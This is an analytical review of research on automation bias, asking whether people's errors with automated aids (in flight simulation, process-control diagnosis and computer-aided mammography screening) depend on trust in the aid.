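# Whether automation bias occurs without trust in the tool

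## What automation bias and trust are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the error of using an automated aid's output in place of other available evidence, and so making a mistake when the aid is wrong. For example, a pilot might rely on a cockpit warning system instead of the gauges, or a doctor might rely on a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray instead of the X-ray itself. Psychologists who studied pilots introduced the term in the 1990s. Researchers now also use it in medicine, law and public administration, and apply it to AI systems as well as older software.

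Automation bias is usually attributed to too much trust in the aid, but *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reported that errors of this sort could coexist with users' stated mistrust of the tool. In breast cancer screening, for example, clinicians known as readers examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide which women to recall for further tests. Some of them use detection software that puts marks, or prompts, on areas that might be cancerous. A reader might think the software unreliable, say so, and still miss cancers it fails to mark, even though she would have caught them on her own. If too much trust causes such errors, she should not be making them.

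There are a few possible explanations for her errors. Misplaced trust may cause such errors after all, and her case may be less clear than it looks. Limited attention, a wish to save effort or uncertainty may cause them even in someone who does not trust the aid at all. Or what she says about the software may be a poor guide to how she uses it, because she still acts on a trust she would not admit to. Choosing between these explanations requires careful definitions, because researchers use "trust", "reliance" and "complacency" loosely, and some definitions determine the answer before anyone has collected data.

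### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to accept the cue as the answer instead of looking for and weighing the information oneself.

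The errors take two forms. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation or prompt, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a message falsely reports a fire. In an omission error, the person fails to act on a real problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter clearly disagrees with the flight plan, or someone reading a scan misses a cancer that the aid did not mark.

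Both forms presuppose that other evidence was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make this a condition of the concept. In their view, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made a mistake, but the mistake isn't automation bias. They add that the evidence must be practically accessible, so they exclude errors by operators with an unreasonable workload. This exclusion makes sense for assigning moral blame, which is their purpose, but it is less helpful for explaining what causes the errors, since overload might cause them without trust.

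Complacency is harder to define. Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what it is or how to measure it, though accounts of it commonly involve contentment, unawareness of danger and failure to look carefully at the raw data. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats complacency and automation bias as interchangeable. Separating them is more useful, because complacency concerns checking, while automation bias concerns errors. A complacent person checks the aid, or the data behind it, less than its known error rate warrants, but may make no error if the aid happens to be right. And since it isn't sensible to check a good aid constantly, even a person who checks as often as she should will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, although investigators often reason as if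 it did.

### The flight-simulation experiment

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of an experiment with the same design and matching error rates.

Eighty students took part, half with the aid and half without. Each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point. In addition, they had to watch a set of gauges and respond when any entered a red zone. A missed gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The aided group also saw messages in one corner of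 the screen that announced these events and recommended a response.

The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could give faulty information or fail to detect an event, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. So participants knew which to believe whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six others it told participants to do something that the gauges or the map contradicted.

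| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives given |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group "65% accuracy" on the unannounced events. That does not fit an average of 2.44 misses in six, whereas the 41% error rate printed by Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) does.)

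The bottom row is as important as the top one. The aid improved people's overall performance because they gained more on the 88 ordinary events than they lost on the other twelve. A participant who always followed the aid without looking at a gauge would have scored 88, almost exactly the average of the aided group. Relying on the aid was therefore not obviously foolish as a general policy, though following it against a gauge known to be accurate was clearly a mistake.

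On average, these participants estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct. Both true figures were 94%. They therefore underestimated the aid, yet still missed events that it failed to announce. This looks like error without trust, but it is far from proof, because an aid that is right about four times in five may seem good enough to someone busy operating a joystick.

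If anything, the differences between participants suggest the opposite. Skitka's table of correlations shows that participants who thought the aid erred more often made fewer omission and commission errors (coefficients between −0.28 and −0.44), but she states the reverse in the text. The table is more believable, because participants who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors (0.44 for omission, 0.59 for commission). Even so, it is hard to tell cause from effect, since people who check the gauges notice more of the aid's errors and so will think less of it.

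### Trust, reliance and distrust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Much of this literature uses that definition, under which trust requires some risk that the agent will not help.

Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the aid (it missed two events this morning) shape an attitude towards it, which is trust. Trust shapes an intention to use the aid or not, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, which means doing what the aid's output suggests, whether the output is a prompt, a recommendation or silence. Lee and See note that workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation also play a part, so trust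 guides reliance but, in their often-quoted phrase, "does not completely determine" it. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. The case of the mammogram reader raises the question of whether the opposite can happen, with an operator relying on an aid without trusting it.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, uses "reliance" only for taking no action when a warning system is silent, and calls acting on its alerts "compliance". Most later work uses "reliance" for both behaviors. In Meyer's terms, undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

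Lee and See define distrust by calibration, the fit between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Someone who expects a poor aid to perform poorly therefore distrusts it in the ordinary sense but not in Lee and See's, because her trust is well calibrated. A person who has no attitude to the aid, such as a student in the first minute of an experiment or a clinician who has never thought about the software, neither trusts nor distrusts it.

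If a person with no opinion of the aid makes an omission error, then trust was not necessary for that error, but she also had no particular reason to be on her guard. An error by someone who expects the aid to fail is more surprising, because that expectation should have led her to check the other evidence. A low score on a trust scale is not enough to show that people err *despite* distrust, since the score could come from suspicion or from indifference.

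### Measuring an attitude and measuring behaviour

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking participants to rate their agreement with statements, commonly on a seven-point scale, or to estimate how often the aid was right. Participants did both in Skitka's questionnaire, rating whether the aid had made responses more accurate and estimating how often it had failed. Strictly speaking, though, these are beliefs about the aid's performance, which precede the attitude that Lee and See define as trust.

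A single overall rating can also hide differences in trust within a system. Lee and See point out that a person may trust one function and not another. A mammogram reader who complains that the software is unreliable may be thinking of all the harmless spots it marks, but she could still find the absence of a mark reassuring. Her low rating would be sincere, but researchers could learn very little from it about the omission errors she is prone to.

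People's accounts of their own practice can be just as misleading. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

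Researchers measure behaviour in several ways. The most common measure, and the usual one for overreliance, is the share of wrong advice that people follow, which was 65% in the flight simulation. Another is verification, meaning the checks people make before they decide, such as opening the drug reference, looking at the gauge or scanning the rest of the film. For omission errors, researchers count the targets that people miss when the aid has missed them too. A person can score well on one measure and badly on another, for instance by checking everything and still following the wrong advice.

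In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate "perceived trust", which comes from ratings, from "demonstrated trust", which researchers infer from behaviour. They observe that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. The term "demonstrated trust" makes this hard to express, because if following an aid counts as trusting it, nobody can follow one without trust, and no experiment could show otherwise. "Reliance" is a better term for the behaviour because it leaves open what causes it.

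### Why an unaided control group is necessary

None of these behavioural measures shows by itself that the aid caused an error. When a reader misses a cancer that the software also missed, the cancer may have been so faint that she would have missed it without the software. To attribute the error to the aid, an experimenter needs to know how often comparable people miss the same targets without it.

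The flight simulation had such a comparison for omission errors. Both groups faced the same six events, and the unaided group missed 3% of them while the aided group missed 41%. The events were easy to catch without the aid, so nearly all of the aided group's misses must be due to it.

The student study had no such comparison for commission errors. Skitka's reason is that nobody can follow a wrong directive that was never given. That is true, but people can take the same wrong action for other reasons, and this baseline can greatly change how many errors are attributed to the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Seventy-five per cent did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist, so the automation accounted for only 50 of the 75 percentage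 points. In the student task the baseline was probably near zero because the gauges were so simple, but the 65% still measures how often students followed the wrong directives, not how much the aid increased errors.

Many recent experiments use each participant as her own control. She answers, sees the advice, then answers again, and any change is the effect of the advice. Raees and Papangelis count 20 of their 22 experiments as using this sequential design and four as showing the advice from the start (some used both). They want more than a tally of agreements because a person who agrees with the AI may already have held the same view, which the sequential design records before the advice appears. However, the design limits the study of omission errors. A participant who must commit to an answer before seeing any prompts has already searched the image, so the experiment cannot detect a tendency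 to search less when expecting prompts.

Even a good control group can show only that the aid made people perform worse, not why. They may have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing was wrong, or false prompts may have used up time they needed for the rest of the image. Only the first is automation bias in the sense of using the aid in place of other evidence.

### Weak and strong automation bias

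Error rates cannot show whether the students who followed wrong directives failed to look at the gauges or looked and still obeyed the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias, in which a person follows the cue, or its absence, without consulting the evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the cue anyway.

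Their example of the weak kind is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with a control condition without decision support. The commission errors were attributed partly to students looking up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

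An example of the strong kind of automation bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025). Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 aided judgements, they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. Twenty-nine of these changes were improvements. In the other 38, about 7% of all aided judgements, an expert replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

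Jovchevski and colleagues link weak bias to negligence and strong bias to overtrust, but the second link is open to question. A reviewer of their paper objected that the pathologists may have lacked confidence in their own estimates, in which case deferring to the AI could be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with an imagined loan officer who is unsure of his own favourable judgement and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its data underrepresent applicants like the one before him. They say he is biased however unsure he feels. That seems right, but it shows only that an unsure person can be wrong to defer, not that he deferred out of trust. Someone who has estimated a percentage by eye and has little confidence in the result may adjust it towards another number just because they have seen that number.

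Weak bias also does not imply that trust was absent, since a person may skip a check precisely because she trusts the aid. The distinction describes what she did with the contrary evidence, and her attitude to the aid has to be established separately. Some cases fit neither description well, as when a person looks at a gauge but doesn't take in the reading. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review for the point that there is little evidence on whether people who commit these errors give contrary information too little weight or neglect it even after attending to it.

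### Definitions that build in trust

The same review by Parasuraman and Manzey describes complacency and automation bias as conscious or unconscious responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". Romeo and Conti also describe automation bias as a result of miscalibrated trust, and treat overreliance and overtrust as the same thing.

This may be correct as a theory, but as a definition it makes the question about the mammogram reader impossible to ask. Suppose experiments showed beyond doubt that she distrusts the software and that its silence leads her to miss cancers. Under this definition, her errors would not be automation bias, because overtrust did not induce them, so they could not count against the claim that automation bias comes from overtrust. The word "unconscious" also makes it possible to argue that she must have trusted the software without knowing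 it, with her error as the only evidence. That argument would be legitimate only if there were some sign of the hidden trust apart from the error it is supposed to explain.

Other definitions leave open whether automation bias requires trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system and does not mention trust. Trust is also absent from the older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated cue replaces a proper search for information. People can fail to search properly for many reasons, including trust. In this neutral sense, automation bias covers any error that arises because a person used an automated cue, or its absence, in place of the other available evidence. The reader's error counts if she relied on the missing mark instead of looking carefully at the film, and whether she trusted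 the software would have to be established separately.

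## The view that misplaced trust causes the errors

Jovchevski and colleagues observe that researchers in ergonomics, law and medicine widely regard overtrust as a primary cause of automation bias. On this view, the mammogram reader misses cancers that the software leaves unmarked because she trusts it more than its performance warrants, whatever she says about it. Supporters of this view have a plausible account of how people learn to use machines, and they can point to experiments in which people became harder to mislead after seeing an aid fail.

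The account grew out of work by Muir, Moray and Lee in the 1980s and 1990s. Lee and See, who drew on that work, conclude that trust usually leads people to use a machine, and that a lack of trust usually leads them to refuse it. They suggest that operators use trust to decide how closely to supervise a sophisticated machine because they cannot work out everything it is doing.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

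According to the theory, trust is harmless when it matches what the aid can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), define misuse as overreliance, which can result in failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the failure to use automation that would do better than the person, because she underestimates its reliability.

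Suppose detection software marks nine cancers in ten. A reader who believes it marks all of them will search unmarked films too little, which is misuse. A reader who believes it marks only half may dismiss marks that deserve a second look, which is disuse.

The theory is appealing largely because it explains two opposite mistakes with one variable. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, started from the observation that operators often make both, underusing some aids and relying too much on others. More recently, researchers have studied disuse under the name algorithm aversion. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, people discount its advice even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. In terms of calibration, seeing the mistake has lowered their trust below the algorithm's actual reliability.

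The theory is harder to apply to a particular person. To show that someone overtrusts an aid, a researcher has to put that person's trust and the aid's reliability on the same scale. This is easy if the person estimates how often the aid is right, but if she rates her trust at seven out of ten, the researcher has no correct rating to compare that with.

The students in the flight simulation did give estimates, but these underrated the aid. Judged by those estimates, they should have underused it, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. A defender of the trust view can reply that the students also knew the gauges were never wrong, so any inclination to believe the aid over a gauge was too much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly describe calibration as matching trust to a system's limits in the situation as well as to its general competence. The reply is reasonable, but it implies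 that a person can underrate an aid overall and still overtrust it in a particular situation, in which case a questionnaire about the aid in general may not detect the overtrust.

### How a good record leads to an error

People often trust an aid before they have used it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better at a task than a human assistant. Lee and See say that trust can form analytically, when a person reasons from the aid's record; analogically, when she judges it by the kind of thing it is; or affectively, when she goes by how she feels about it.

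Experience then changes this first impression. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, summarise the classic demonstration, Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust rose gently while the pumps worked and dropped steeply on trials 26 and 40, when the experimenters made a pump fail. Lee and Moray used a time-series model in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump had failed. Because trust carries over between trials, a run of good trials builds it gradually, and a fault can still affect it on later trials.

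As trust in an aid grows, checking its advice starts to seem like wasted effort. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that a person who has repeatedly received good advice puts less work into cross-checking it. If the aid is reliable, checking less does no harm, so she learns that she can check even less. Luedtke and Moebus call a similar process "learned carelessness".

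The change does not show in her performance until the aid makes a mistake. She no longer looks at the data that would have shown her the mistake, so she accepts a wrong diagnosis or takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

Trust can also mislead someone who checks the evidence. If she trusts the aid more than the gauge or her own judgement, she may see that they disagree and side with the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate. They then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those whom a supposed AI had advised to cooperate. Advice that supposedly came from an expert had no significant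 effect. These participants had already looked at the evidence and formed a view, so a high opinion of AI explains their behaviour better than a failure to check.

In the last step, users notice an error and trust the tool less, which should make them start checking it again. Yang and colleagues studied this step in 75 people, who memorised pictures and then tried to pick out the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. They chose first on their own and then again after a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust after every pair. The aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. A failure also lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was wrong.

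After each pair of pictures, participants learned whether their final answer was right, and because there were only two options, they could work out whether the aid had been right too. Many users outside the laboratory get no such feedback. A radiologist who agrees with the software that a scan is clear may learn of a missed tumour months later, or never. People who have stopped checking are also the least likely to notice the errors that would lead them to start checking again.

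### The two feedback loops and the role of attention

Manzey and colleagues describe these steps as two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and checking falls further when nothing bad happens as a result. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust, so checking increases. They expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success, but a reliable aid succeeds far more often than it fails, so the positive loop has many more chances to operate. If this is right, the aids that fail least often should produce the most complacency.

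Such feedback is also part of the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which tries to explain complacency and automation bias together. The model's main mechanism is attention. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. According to the summary by Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis, and when it does not give a confidence level for each case. Time limits, accountability and individual differences also affect bias.

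Parasuraman and Manzey also describe complacency and automation bias as induced by overtrust. This is compatible with explaining the errors by inattention if trust determines where attention goes. An operator who is steering, logging readings and answering calls has too much to do and must neglect something, and she neglects the automated task rather than the steering because she trusts the automation. Misplaced trust would then cause the error by drawing her attention away from the automated task.

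However, something other than trust could lead her to neglect the automated task. The steering may be more urgent, the gauges may be awkward to read, or an instructor may have told her to put the steering first. In each case she would make the same error without overtrusting the automation. Supporters of the trust view therefore need evidence that trust caused the inattention, not only that inattention causes automation bias.

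### Experiments in which the aid fails

Manzey and colleagues list the 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues among those that found strong effects of an aid's failures on trust and reliance. Dzindolet and others also found in 2002 that trust can rise for poor reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues report that participants trusted an aid more once they had an explanation of why it might err, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The overtrust that the theory describes therefore seems to occur. Whether it leads people to check less is a separate question, which a group in Berlin has studied in most detail.

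In the Berlin experiments, participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a fault occurs, an aid proposes a diagnosis, which the participant can accept straight away or check first by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each reading stays visible for ten seconds. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. Since each fault has known symptoms, the experimenters can work out which readings a participant needed to check the diagnosis and count how many she looked at before accepting it. They can therefore measure complacency independently of whether she made an error.

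Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task to test whether people become more careful if the aid fails during training. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis, and that these participants had generally been checking the aid's diagnoses too little. People who had never seen the aid fail had a stronger tendency to accept diagnoses without proper checks.

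A related experiment suggests that the benefit of such training is narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 participants. Some experienced failures of the aid's alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. This fits Lee and See's point that people can trust one function of a system and not another.

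Manzey and colleagues included an unaided group in an experiment with 56 engineering students to find out how many would misdiagnose the fault without help. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students accepted it, whereas only one of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. The aid clearly caused most of the errors, but trust was not the only influence on checking. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, students looked at 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91.1% of the necessary checks for the hardest. The aid had been equally reliable on both kinds of fault, so the extra effort of checking the hardest faults explains the difference better than trust does.

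Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in, and ran another experiment to test this.

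### Trust, checking and errors in the same people

Among these studies, the further experiment tests the trust view most directly, because it tracked trust, checking and errors in the same people. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it. Eighty-eight engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test before they first used the aid. The experimenters told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them always to check its diagnoses.

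The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half the students. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one, and the session ended when the student accepted or rejected it.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
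| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to make an error by following it, as the trust view predicts. The difference between the two totals was statistically significant, but there were only eleven errors altogether. If one more student had erred in the bottom row and one fewer in the top row, the difference would not have been significant.

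Reichenbach and colleagues analysed trust and checking over time in the two groups with long sessions. Students rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and fell sharply after the failure at the end. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. The students who had seen the early failure also checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4% on average compared with 92.0% in the other group.

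As the causal chain predicts, a failure lowered trust, increased checking and reduced errors. But the students who saw no early failure did not check the aid significantly less as the session went on, even though they trusted it more. Fewer of these students erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore supports the negative loop but not the positive one, which is supposed to explain how people become complacent. Two hours may have been too short for carelessness to develop in students who had just heard a warning.

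The students who did see an early failure are harder to explain on the trust view. Their trust recovered, but their checking stayed almost complete. If trust controlled checking, they should have checked less as their trust returned. In the bottom row of the table, nobody erred after five correct diagnoses, when trust was still low, but two people did after 20, when it had recovered. The trust view predicts this pattern, but two people are too few to establish it.

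Besides lowering students' trust, the early failure showed them that the warning was serious and what a wrong diagnosis looked like next to the real readings. Either lesson could have made them more careful, even if their trust had never changed.

The students answered questions immediately after the final diagnosis, and their answers suggest how the errors arose. Of the eleven who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked every necessary reading. Four had checked them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading they had opened showed it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason. By comparison, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

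So at most one of the eleven seems to have weighed the evidence and preferred the aid. The other ten errors involved some failure of attention. Trust may have caused that failure, but Reichenbach and colleagues compare the average trust of groups. They do not report whether the students who erred had trusted the aid more than the others. Yang and colleagues also recorded trust and decisions in the same people, but they did so to explain changes in trust, not errors.

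### What the view predicts

If misplaced trust causes the errors, among people who use the same aid for the same task, those who distrust it should check more, follow less of its wrong advice, and miss fewer of the problems it fails to flag. But this correlation would be only weak evidence, because the checking may have caused the distrust, as it may have in the flight simulation.

A better test is to change people's trust and see whether their errors change with it. If misplaced trust causes the errors, lowering people's trust should reduce their errors even if workload, skill and the effort of checking stay the same. An early failure of the aid does not isolate trust, because people also learn other things from it. Falsely telling people that the aid performs badly would come closer, provided that this lowered their trust without giving them practice in catching errors.

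How much a negative result would matter depends on how strong the trust view's claim is. If overtrust is necessary for automation bias, one clear case of the bias in someone who does not overtrust the aid refutes the view. Many of the view's supporters make a weaker claim. Lee and See acknowledge that trust does not completely determine reliance, and Parasuraman and Riley list mental workload and risk alongside trust as influences on whether people use automation. On this weaker version, some distrustful people will still make errors when they are busy or tired, but they should make fewer than trusting people under the same conditions. Both versions would be undermined if distrustful mammogram readers missed unmarked cancers as often as trusting ones.

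## The mammography studies behind the claim that trust is not needed

The example of a mammogram reader who distrusts her software but still misses the cancers it doesn't mark comes from research at City University, London. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability, and Peter Ayton, a psychologist, wanted to predict how often a clinician and a computer would fail together. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence that detection software can cause experienced readers to miss cancers, but very little evidence that the readers who missed them distrusted the software.

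### The trial that found no average effect

The City group began with data from another team's British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a commercial tool that puts prompts on digitised mammograms. Taylor, Champness and colleagues reported the trial in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005). Two people commonly read each mammogram in the UK screening programme, and the trial's organisers wanted to know whether a less qualified reader with the tool, such as a radiographer, could replace the second radiologist.

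The 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Routine screening had detected 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, and a panel of radiologists later judged these misses to be oversights.

Each reader judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The prompts appeared on a paper printout, and readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at it. In training, they learned how often prompts typically appear and saw examples of cases where the tool tends to prompt inappropriately.

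Taylor and colleagues found that the prompts made no significant difference to readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without the tool and 24.2% with it. They recalled 18.3% of healthy women without it and 18.2% with it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the trial in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* and found signs that readers had responded to the tool. This counts against the obvious explanation that they ignored its prompts. They had reason to ignore them, because the tool had marked the films of 99 of the 120 healthy women, so most of its prompts wasted the reader's time. But readers wrongly recalled healthy women whose films had no prompts 15.5% of the time without the tool and 9.7% of the time with it. When the films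 did have prompts, the tool made no significant difference. Readers seem to have found the absence of prompts reassuring.

This reassurance helped when the woman was healthy, but it could do harm if she had a cancer the tool missed. The trial included only 15 such cancers. Readers missed them 57.1% of the time without the tool and 59.4% with it, a difference too small to establish harm.

The decisions that readers changed hint at harm from the tool. Sometimes a reader recalled a cancer in only one of the two sessions, with the tool or without it. When the tool had marked the cancer correctly, the reader missed it with the tool in 113 of 260 such pairs of decisions, compared with 89 of 162 when the tool had failed to mark it. Alberdi and colleagues found this difference statistically significant (p = 0.027), but their test treated every pair as independent, although the same readers and cancers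 appeared many times. The counts also show that experts often change their minds about a film for reasons unrelated to the tool.

### Twenty readers with the tool and nineteen without

The City group needed more examples of the tool's misses to learn more about them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 new cases from a collection that the tool's manufacturer had used to train its software. Thirty were cancers. The tool had marked ten of these correctly, put prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and put no prompts on the other nine. It had therefore missed 20 of the 30 cancers, compared with 15 of 60 in the trial.

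Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new cases once, with the tool. The researchers wanted the session to seem like a continuation of the trial, so they kept the number of cases the same and the number of correctly marked cancers similar. They did not tell the readers that the tool would miss far more cancers than before.

Alberdi and colleagues had not planned an unaided group at this stage, because they only wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when the tool does. But the readers recalled just 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using the tool in the trial had recalled 76%. Either the tool had misled them or the new cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, they recruited 19 other readers, who read the same 60 cases without the tool.

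| Cancers recalled | With the tool (20 readers) | Without the tool (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 that the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 with prompts only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no prompts | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations turned out to be partly right. The unaided readers also did worse than is usual in screening, where readers recall about 80% of cancers, so the cases were hard. But they did much better than the aided readers, above all on the cancers with no prompts. (In a 2005 conference abstract, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, give the figures for these cancers as 46% with the tool and 88% without it. The journal paper has both numbers in its results for the unaided readers, 46% for unmarked cancers and 88% for unmarked healthy women, so the abstract seems to have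 taken them from the wrong places.)

Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the films. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was, and estimated how many of their colleagues would recall it. Their estimates closely matched the number of unaided readers who had done so. Based on the senior readers' judgements, Alberdi and colleagues classed six cancers as probably undetectable and repeated the analysis without them.

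| Cancers recalled, without the six | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 remaining cancers | 61% | 73% |
| 9 with prompts only in the wrong places | 55% | 67% |
| 5 with no prompts | 33% | 54% |

The differences were smaller but still statistically significant. However, four of the six excluded cancers had no prompts, so the comparison of 33% with 54% depends on films from only five women. The statistics indicate that the two groups of readers differed on these films, but not how far the result would hold for other unmarked cancers.

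### Whether the tool caused the difference

The researchers added the unaided group as an afterthought, so they could not assign readers at random. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. If qualifications mattered, this difference should have favoured the aided group, so it does not explain why that group missed more cancers.

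It is harder to rule out that the aided readers were less willing to recall anyone. They recalled fewer women of every kind, including those with cancers that the tool had marked correctly (though this difference was not significant). They also wrongly recalled 6% of the healthy women whose films had no prompts, compared with 12% for the unaided readers. With the six doubtful cancers excluded, the aided readers' odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of the unaided readers whatever the tool had done, with odds ratios of 0.42 for unmarked cancers, 0.47 for correctly marked ones and 0.47 for healthy women without prompts.

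Missing prompts alone would not explain why the aided readers recalled correctly marked cancers less often than the unaided readers did. The results look more like a general reluctance to recall. The tool could have caused this reluctance, perhaps because readers waited for a prompt before deciding to recall. The aided group may also have happened to include more people who were already reluctant. All 20 aided readers and 11 of the unaided ones had taken part in the earlier trial, so the researchers could have compared how the two groups performed there without the tool, but they report no such comparison.

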